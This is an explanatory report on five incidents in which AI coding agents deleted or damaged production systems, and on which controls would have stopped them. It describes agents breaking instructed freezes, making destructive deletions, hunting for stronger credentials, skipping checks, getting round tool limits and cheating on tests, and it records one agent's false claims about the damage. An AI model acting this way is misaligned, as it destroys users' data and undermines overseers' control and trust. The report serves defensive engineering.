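In most of the best-documented incidents, coding agents caused the damage by acting directly, outside the deployment pipeline. The agent usually had or found a credential that could delete production data, and sometimes the only safeguard was a written instruction. The five cases below date from July 2025 to July 2026. In the case at Amazon's online shop, unlike the others, an engineer made the mistake after following an AI tool's advice.

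### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent could still reach live data because Replit used one database for both development and production. SaaStr admitted that it had never considered that possibility.

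After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the production database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but the platform did not block commands that broke the freeze. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on services like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke his again, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

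The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building for nine days. Its widely quoted statement that it had "panicked" may also be inaccurate, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text, which may not match what caused the action. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and restricting the agent to development databases by default. It also promised a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

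### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported what followed, citing four people familiar with the matter, and GeekWire covered both that report and Amazon's reply. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on.

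The Financial Times's sources said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon called the event extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it.

Amazon blames the misconfigured role and argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon disputes who was at fault but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, but one repairing a live service would probably have tried a smaller fix first. Amazon has a reason to play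 down the agent's part because it sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it weekly. The newspaper's version is hard to check because its sources are anonymous.

The Financial Times reported a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The missing control was a requirement that a second person approve access to production, which Amazon added afterwards. Amazon's statement describes the new safeguards but not how engineers restored the service.

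### Amazon's online shop, March 2026

An engineer in Amazon's retail business, who had the necessary access, followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents on the site in one week, including a six-hour failure that shut shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, but its statement doesn't identify which incident involved the tools.

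The newspaper saw two versions of an internal Amazon document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and the second omitted that line. A change can be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, so both claims could be literally true. But a pattern over several months is a bigger problem than one bad piece of advice. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon removed the line because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

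Amazon's own account is more useful for identifying the missing control. The company wrote that its systems allowed an engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have". A tighter limit on how far an error could spread would have helped whether the bad advice came from an AI tool, the wiki itself or a colleague. Amazon says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. According to CNBC, a senior vice president also promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop, though Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

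### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It searched for another and found a token (a string that works like a password) for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

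With that token, the agent sent Railway a single command to delete the storage volume that held the production database, apparently assuming the volume belonged to staging. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

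Crane and Railway agree that the agent used a Railway token stored in a file, but disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says every Railway token can do everything. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that this token had the broadest scope available, and that Railway also offered narrower ones, down to a single project and environment. He concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is partly right, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in how many systems they cover, not in which operations they permit. Crane could have limited the token to one environment, but apparently not to managing domains.

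Two safeguards failed. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions through the programming interface (API), which the agent used, took effect immediately.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirm the recovery. As at Replit, the first report of permanent loss was wrong, because the newer backups still existed and the deletion had only hidden them from the dashboard.

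### A live database in place of a test one, July 2026

A developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent also had permission to run commands and repair the database's schema (the structure of its tables). Antipov (2026) reconstructs the case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* from the developer's Reddit post.

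The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database schemas. Older versions of Prisma work out what a schema should look like by emptying a disposable "shadow" database and replaying the schema's whole history of changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated history.

The reset affected all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished completely because the old history didn't include them. This time the agent stopped, checked the damage and reported it to the developer. Backups and other copies restored most of the content, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

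No restricted role, separate test database or confirmation step prevented the data loss. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the main and shadow databases the same address, but the software didn't check. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden of Prisma (2026) blames such losses on the tool rather than the agent. He is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, so he has a commercial interest, although the tool he faults is his own company's.

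### Instructed and enforced limits

| Case | Route to production | Limit that failed | Instructed or enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Direct action | Freeze declared in the conversation | Instructed only |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Direct action, going by the Financial Times's account | Permissions of the engineer's role | Enforced, but too broad |
| Amazon's online shop | An engineer's action, by a route Amazon hasn't specified | Cap on how far one error could spread | Absent or too weak |
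| PocketOS | Direct action | Rules in the agent's prompt, and the token's permissions | Rules instructed only; permissions enforced, but too broad |
| July 2026 database | Direct action | Warning in the tool's documentation | Instructed only |

None of the five is a clear case of a faulty change passing through a full pipeline, but that doesn't show that such changes are rare, because they are less likely to be reported. A deleted database makes a dramatic story, and a founder or hobbyist can post it the same evening. When an agent's code passes review and breaks a feature a week later, the company usually records a bug and may never mention the agent. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by AI agents with no attacker involved, but Cyera is a data security company that sells protection against this kind of damage. Published cases show how agents can cause incidents,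 but they can't give a rate without the number of times agents worked on live systems safely.

These incidents also don't prove that instructions are useless, since nobody publishes the cases where an agent obeyed. But even a high rate of obedience may not be enough. If a company's agents encounter 5,000 situations a year where deleting data would get the task done, and they follow a rule against it 999 times out of 1,000, they will still break the rule about five times a year. Using credentials that can't delete anything would prevent those deletions, provided that somebody set the permissions correctly and the agents can't reach a stronger credential.

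An enforced limit also has to cover every route to the result it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites or in its own tools. In some, it reached data that a website had put behind a token or a fee. In others, it used an outside web service to get past a limit on its page-fetching tool. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted.

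Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal, so these weren't production incidents on the scale of the five above. They matter here because a limit on one tool did not limit the agent as a whole. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This limit is less selective but leaves fewer gaps.

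### What access controls would have changed

An agent that works under an engineer's role can do everything the engineer can, and this appears to be how Kiro deleted an environment. If the agent has its own identity, the company can restrict it, or require a second person's approval for its actions, without applying the same rules to the engineer. The access log then also shows which of them ran a command. Antipov recommends treating an agent as a full system account that will eventually run any command available to it, and giving it read-only access by default.

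A separate identity helps little if the agent can find stronger credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other tokens. The most reliable remedy is to keep production credentials off any machine where an agent works. When an agent needs one, the minimal permissions that AWS recommended for human operators would help. At PocketOS, a Railway token limited to the staging environment would probably have failed when the agent tried to delete a production volume.

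Credentials should also expire. Suppose a developer creates a token that never expires for a ten-minute job in January, then forgets about it. An agent that finds the token in April has whatever access the developer had in January. A one-hour expiry would prevent this, but it would not prevent damage within that hour, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Deletion protection helps in some cases where an agent has access anyway. A delayed ("soft") delete marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have reduced his 30-hour crisis to a brief outage. Railway now applies that delay to every deletion through its API and also delays the removal of backups. The delay works only if the agent can't cancel it, and it protects only the object that the platform is asked to delete. In the July 2026 case, the database survived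 but its contents were lost, so a delay on deleting databases would not have helped.

The tool that sends commands to a database can catch some of these errors. Madden describes a setting in the new version of Prisma that blocks any command to delete or update rows without specifying which ones. In the example of the shop with the doubled delivery charges, this would stop an agent that left out the condition selecting the 2,000 affected orders, but not one that wrote the wrong condition. Madden acknowledges that no tool can restrain a program that has the database's credentials and connects directly.

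Infrastructure changes need separate steps for planning and applying. In the planning step, software compares the current system with the desired one and lists everything it would create, alter or destroy. Applying the plan should ideally require a credential that the agent doesn't have. If Kiro's work had gone through a planning step, "delete and recreate the environment" would have appeared as a list of deletions before anything happened.

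Prisma's new version plans database schema changes without connecting to any database, and labels each operation by type, including whether it destroys data. A company could let additions through automatically and hold deletions for a person to review. Each plan also records the schema version it starts from, and doesn't run if the database is at a different version. This would stop many plans from running on the wrong database, but a plan meant for a test copy could still run on a production database if their schemas match.

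A planning mode in the agent's own software is a weaker barrier than withholding credentials from the agent, because the mode can have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which an agent deleted files after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the controls that apply to it. In another case from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Some tools encourage this, Madden notes, because their error messages name the option that overrides the warning. A separate identity from the one that does the work should therefore control permission settings, review rules, logging and the creation of new permissions. When an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude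 to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it.

### How often people accept confirmation prompts

A simpler safeguard is to have the agent ask before each risky command, but people nearly always say yes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when asked about a whole piece of work.

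Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that the prompts wear people down.

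The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so developers on a real system may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model judges each command and blocks the risky ones. But even if the true rate were several times higher than 13.6%, the prompts would still be poor protection for a production database.

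A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans, so fewer people will see a prompt for each command.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. The agent can't overrule it, so it is an enforced control, but it sometimes fails. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the automated check missed 17%, or about nine. Usually it classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Restricting a credential so that it can't delete doesn't depend on judging whether the user agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for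 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Approval prompts could work better if they were rarer and easier to understand. The command that emptied the July 2026 database, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so a person asked to approve it would have had to look up whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A useful prompt would have named the production database and warned that its backups would also be deleted. Crane wants platforms to require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply by text message or email. If the platform asked only before destroying live data, most developers would seldom see the prompt and would be less likely to approve it out of habit.

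## Do automated tests and small batches still work when an agent writes the code?

For changes that go through the pipeline, automated tests and small batches have the best reputation of any control, but both lose some of their value when an agent writes the code. Tests help most when the expected result comes from somewhere other than the agent. Small batches help as long as faults show up faster than new changes go out. Neither control restrains actions the agent takes directly, outside the pipeline.

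### What a test can catch

An automated test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for the online shop might place an order, correct the address and check that the total includes a single £4 delivery charge. The comparison, called an assertion, detects only departures from the result its author specified, so it misses faults that nobody anticipated. The test also misses faults that appear only in conditions it doesn't recreate, such as two customers buying the last item at once.

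Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, traced the causes of 198 serious failures, randomly sampled from those users had reported in five widely used data systems (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis). A unit test could reproduce 77% of them. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these 48, the software had detected a smaller error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could easily have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48.

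Many of the faults were crude. In one, a developer had left a log message and the comment "TODO" where the code should have handled a central component restarting. When the component restarted, jobs hung, and the user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop them.

The 58% slightly overstates the value of tests. It includes 35% of catastrophes where a code scanner or a reviewer could have spotted the mistake without running the code. In the other 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. A further 34% involved situations the developers hadn't foreseen. For example, one machine with faulty memory reported nearly every block of data it read as corrupt. The central server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as unrecoverable.

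Hindsight also inflates these percentages, because it is much easier to write a test for a known fault than to think of the fault beforehand. Most of the 198 failures needed two or more events to trigger them, usually in a particular order. The sample also came from bug trackers, where configuration mistakes are less likely to appear, and it contained only failures that had already got past thorough testing, so it doesn't show what share of all faults tests stop. It does suggest where more tests would help, and agents may be well suited to writing them, since forcing every error handler to run is more tedious than difficult.

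DORA's evidence is broader and less direct. In their 2018 survey report, Forsgren and colleagues named continuous testing (running automated tests throughout development) among the technical practices that drive high delivery performance. But a team could score well on delivery performance just because tests let it release faster, even if it had no fewer failures.

### The arithmetic of batches

If each change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, as in the FCA's records, a company that releases changes one at a time can expect 1.6% of its deployments to fail. A deployment of 50 changes succeeds only if all 50 are sound, so its chance of failing is 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%. The expected number of bad changes is the same either way, at about 16 in every 1,000. These would cause about 16 failed deployments if released one at a time, but about 11 in batches of 50, because some batches would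 contain more than one.

Batch size could explain much of a well-known DORA comparison. DORA estimated that in 2018 elite teams deployed 1,460 times a year and 7.5% of their changes failed, while low performers deployed 32 times and 53% failed. If the low performers had packed the same 1,460 changes into their 32 deployments, about 46 in each, a 1.6% risk per change would have produced a 52% failure rate without their code being any worse. By the same estimates, elite teams had about 110 failed deployments a year and low performers had 17. The calculation is rough, since low performers probably made fewer changes and both failure rates are midpoints of wide bands.

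Small batches therefore make each bad change easier to find, undo and review, but don't by themselves reduce the number of bad changes. When a batch of 50 fails, an engineer can test a version with only the first 25 changes for the fault, then keep halving. That takes up to six rounds, or an hour at ten minutes a round. If the fault appears only under real traffic and each round needs an hour's observation on a canary, the search can take most of a working day. About a third of failing batches would contain a second bad change, so the engineer may have to search again.

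An agent can search a failed batch for the bad change unattended, which makes large batches easier to manage than they used to be. But the team normally has to end the outage first by rolling back the whole batch, and in a batch of 50 that can remove 49 good changes along with the bad one. If one of them was a security fix, the system is exposed again until the search ends.

There is less evidence that small changes are safer per line of code. The FCA's review listed the size of changes among the causes of failure, but large changes also tend to be more difficult. Storer and DeBellis (2025), in *Introducing the DORA AI Capabilities Model*, reported that working in small batches amplified AI's positive influence on product performance and reduced friction for teams, neither of which is a measure of failures. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to speed up slow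 software, found that maintainers accepted small fixes that removed code more often than large additions. Whether maintainers would have accepted a large fix if it had been cut down is untested.

Telling a team to work in small batches will achieve little while each release takes a lot of effort, because agents then put more changes into each one. Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, published in October 2026 by a company that sells build and test tools, predicts that releases will get smaller as automation reduces that effort.

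### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the agent misreads the report about double delivery charges and concludes that no customer should pay for delivery twice in one day. It changes the code to waive the charge on a second order, and adds a test that places two orders and checks that delivery on the second is free. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code, and the shop loses £4 on every repeat order.

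An older test that places two separate orders and expects two charges would stop this change. Develocity describes a test suite as the codebase's memory of where the code has broken. Old tests work equally well whoever writes the new code, so they are the part of testing that carries over best to agents. Having the agent write many new tests can't make up for a shortage of old ones, because the new tests will repeat whatever the agent misunderstood.

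New tests may also check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) analysed 86,156 sets of edits to test files by five coding agents in public GitHub projects. In 80.2% of the sets, the added lines contained no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists.

That figure overstates the problem. When an agent edits an existing test file, the file may have strong assertions outside the edited lines. The classifier also counted every plain true-or-false check as weak, although some tests need one. Among newly created test files, which give a fairer picture, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better. But even a strong assertion can check for the wrong thing, as in the delivery example. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in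 which language models often wrote assertions that matched what the code did rather than what it should have done, so buggy code can pass its tests.

*Merged, Not Measured* covers 30 merged fixes that were meant to make software faster. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code. These tests can still confirm that a fix left the software's output unchanged, as it should, but they can't show that it made the software faster.

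### How often passing code is fit to merge

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in software projects. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure for strict or inconsistent reviewing, because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged.

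Not all of the rejected half would have caused incidents, since many changes were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others had more serious faults: they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later agents may well have closed part of the gap.

A failed test was much more reliable evidence about a patch than a passed one. METR had the maintainers review rejected patches for 27 of the tasks, and for only one task did they find a valid patch that the tests had rejected. Teams can therefore block a release with some confidence when tests fail, but they have less reason to release code only because it passed.

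### Cheating on the tests

An agent can also satisfy a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent asked to make a failing checkout test pass might delete the test, loosen the assertion, or write code that returns the right total only for the one order the test uses.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, puts agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and records how often they cheat. As of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

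These rates don't translate directly into tampered tests per pull request. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so shortcuts are probably easier to find in them than in ordinary work. The rates also include behavior other than test tampering. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was also 4.1%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. These limitations wouldn't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so the choice of model is itself a control.

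Agents that rarely cheat on tests when working alone may cheat more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. In another experiment, agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

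A software project's merged code and old pull requests form a similar shared record. Vaid's instructions came close to inviting agents to optimize for the tests, so a team that words its tasks differently may see less cheating. The results still suggest that a team should both reject a cheat and remove the rejected code from anything its other agents can read.

User complaints show that agents tamper with tests outside experiments, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving agents. Of its 3,607 reports, an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and they miss cases where the user never noticed a weakened test.

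### Protecting and testing the tests

Four remedies deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new test must fail on the old code | Tests that don't touch the fault | A misread task |
| Mutation testing | Tests that wouldn't notice a fault | A misread task |
| Tests the agent can't edit | Deleted or weakened tests | Code written to fit the visible tests |
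| Tests held back from the agent | Code written to fit the visible tests, and a misread task if someone else wrote the tests | Whatever their author didn't think of |

The check that takes the least work is to run each new test on the old code first. A test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new version. *Merged, Not Measured* recommends this for performance tests, and the check would have flagged the 17 cases above. It needs only one extra test run and no human attention. But the agent's mistaken test for free delivery would pass this check, because the old code did charge for the second order.

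Mutation testing extends the idea with a tool that makes many copies of the code and plants one small fault in each. It might delete the line that adds the delivery charge in one copy and replace "more than" with "at least" in another. The tool then runs the tests on every copy. If the tests detect 30 of 40 planted faults, the score is 75%, and the other ten show where the tests have gaps. Some planted faults don't change the code's behaviour, so a perfect score may be impossible. The method is also slow. With a five-minute test suite, 40 copies take 200 minutes of computing, so a company might use it only for payments and other critical code.

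Banik and colleagues cite research in which feedback from mutation testing improved the assertions that language models wrote, but the research relied on carefully prepared prompts that agents working alone don't have. Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the existing code is changed, so if the code implements the wrong rule, tests that enforce that rule can still score 100%.

Making tests uneditable is an enforced control, like a restricted credential. The pipeline takes the existing tests from a protected copy and ignores the agent's version. The protection has to cover the settings that decide which tests run, or the agent could leave a test intact and skip it. A total ban on editing tests would block legitimate work, since a deliberate change to the delivery price has to change the test that expects £4. A workable rule lets agents add tests freely but requires a person to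 approve any edit or deletion. Reviewers would then have a short list of changes to read closely.

The rule should also cover repeated runs. If a timing fault makes a test fail half the time, an agent allowed to run it three times and keep the best result will get a pass 87.5% of the time. About a quarter of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied were similarly intermittent, even when the same events happened in the same order. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reran agents' own tests on 2,945 finished patches, and for 450 of them (about 15%) the test was missing or didn't pass twice in a row with the same count. A pipeline that records every attempt, and treats one failure among several passes as a fault to investigate, would expose some of these.

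An agent can still write code to fit a test it can read but not edit. Held-back tests prevent this because they run only after the agent has finished. SWE-bench uses such tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent sees the code and a description of the problem, and two sets of tests then run on its patch, one to check that the fix works and one to check that nothing else broke. METR's result therefore measures what held-back tests leave for reviewers to find, at least for agents from 2024 and 2025. It doesn't measure how much cheating these tests prevent, which would require a comparison with agents that could see them.

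Even when tests are held back, an agent may find the answers. NIST has reported agents solving test tasks, including some from SWE-bench Verified, with information they weren't supposed to have. Held-back tests may also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests from existing pull requests are often written to validate one specific change, so they can reject a different but correct solution. Whoever writes a held-back test should therefore work from the requirement ("one delivery charge per order"), not from a particular piece of code. The pipeline should also give the agent as little detail as possible about why it failed, since an agent that gets a detailed report and ten more attempts can reconstruct much of the test.

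To test whether its agents cheat, a team can plant shortcuts in their tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added shortcuts to a set of coding tasks so that software could record when an agent took one, without relying on anyone's judgement. A company could do the same in a few routine tasks each month, for example by leaving a file of expected answers where the agent will find it.

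### Fifty small changes in an hour

A pipeline can enforce a size limit by refusing any pull request above a threshold, such as 300 changed lines. But an agent can almost instantly split a 5,000-line change into 17 pieces that each meet the limit. The pipeline should therefore also require that each piece passes the tests and can be reverted without breaking the others, because pieces that fail either condition are still effectively one large change.

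It may be better to remove the parts of an agent's change that the task didn't need. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examines a method that reverts each part in turn and leaves it out if the agent's tests still pass. But if none of those tests triggers a certain error handler, the method will delete the handler, creating the kind of gap that Yuan and colleagues found behind most catastrophes.

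Splitting a large release into small changes helps less when they ship in quick succession. If 50 changes go out in an hour, one ships every 72 seconds. If a fault takes ten minutes to trigger an alarm, about eight more changes will have shipped after the bad one. That leaves nine possible causes, and finding the right one could take up to four rounds of halving the list. If the alarm takes an hour, all 50 changes are possible causes, as they would have been in a single release. In practice, the batch size is the number of changes that ship before a fault triggers an alarm.

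The pieces still have some advantages. The pipeline has tested each one separately, the log records when each went live, and an engineer can undo one without the rest if nothing later depends on it. But if all 50 come from one misreading of the task, the search will identify the first piece that did visible harm, and reverting it will leave the other 49 in place. It is then more useful to undo everything that came from that task, so the pipeline should record which task each change belongs to.

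To have only one recent change to suspect when something fails, the company would have to wait ten minutes between changes, and all 50 changes would take more than eight hours. Changes to unrelated systems could go out in parallel. For a single system, a company that limits the lines per change also needs to limit how many changes can go live before the first has had time to fail.

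## What does a second reviewer catch?

A reviewer who knows what the customer complained about can notice that an agent misread the task, which the agent's own tests can't reveal. Besides finding mistakes, two-person review stops anyone from changing production alone, including a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen password, or an agent working through a developer's account. A review can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. For example, an AI reviewer may find more faults than a tired colleague, but if the author can switch it off or reword its instructions, one person still controls the release.

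### What human reviewers find

Most review comments are about maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than faults. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that classic studies put the maintainability share at about 75%, and *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of comments address security. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a review gives. These shares don't measure how many faults reviewers catch, since a single comment can prevent an outage and clearer code may have fewer faults later.

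Studies disagree on whether well-reviewed code has fewer defects after release. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes studies in which code with more review coverage and discussion had fewer defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated one of the best known of these studies on its original data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, then applied the method to Google's Chrome browser. The paper modelled each component's later defects using its size, its earlier defects, and review measures such as the number of changes merged without discussion. Models without the review measures fitted the data as well or better.

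Krutauz and colleagues suggest that lack of discussion may have looked more harmful in the earlier result than it was, because changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many past defects, and such files keep having defects. Chrome requires a review of every change, so their data mostly compare thorough reviews with light ones and don't show that review is useless.

Reviewers also do worse on large changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which larger changes drew a smaller proportion of useful comments. Krutauz and colleagues counted a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), an account of twelve weeks of agent-driven development at the startup Bashi AI, describes a fairly typical agent-assisted pull request with 922 changed lines. Reviewing it at 200 lines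 an hour would take more than four and a half hours.

Both of Bashi AI's engineers told their manager, Manji, that their reviews mattered when they checked a change against something outside the code they were reviewing. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the pipeline. Both thought they added little when they only read the changed lines or confirmed the pipeline's results. Two engineers' answers to their own manager are weak evidence, but they suggest that a reviewer's time is better spent running a change than rereading it.

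### Four hundred changes a day

Suppose a company's agents produce 400 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 133 hours a day, or about 17 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days. Twenty minutes is optimistic, because someone reviewing 200 lines an hour would cover only 67 lines in that time. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, according to Manji. At 20 minutes each, it would need more than 1,250 full-time reviewers. Its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line.

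A company with four reviewers who can each spare two hours a day has 72 seconds of review time for each of its 400 daily changes. It can leave most changes unreviewed, approve them after a glance, or have an AI review them.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's.

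The trend is also uncertain. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14%, the rate for people's pull requests, by early 2026. Amplifying's figure of 54.5% for the summer of 2026 doesn't fit this trend, although its sample was small. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, nobody other than the developer who prompted the agent examined the change. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

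It is also unclear whether reviewers rush agents' changes. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' changes merge several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merges, but the difference was negligible. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that conversations between reviewers and authors were 11.8% longer when the code came from an AI, which suggests that reviewers were not simply rubber-stamping it.

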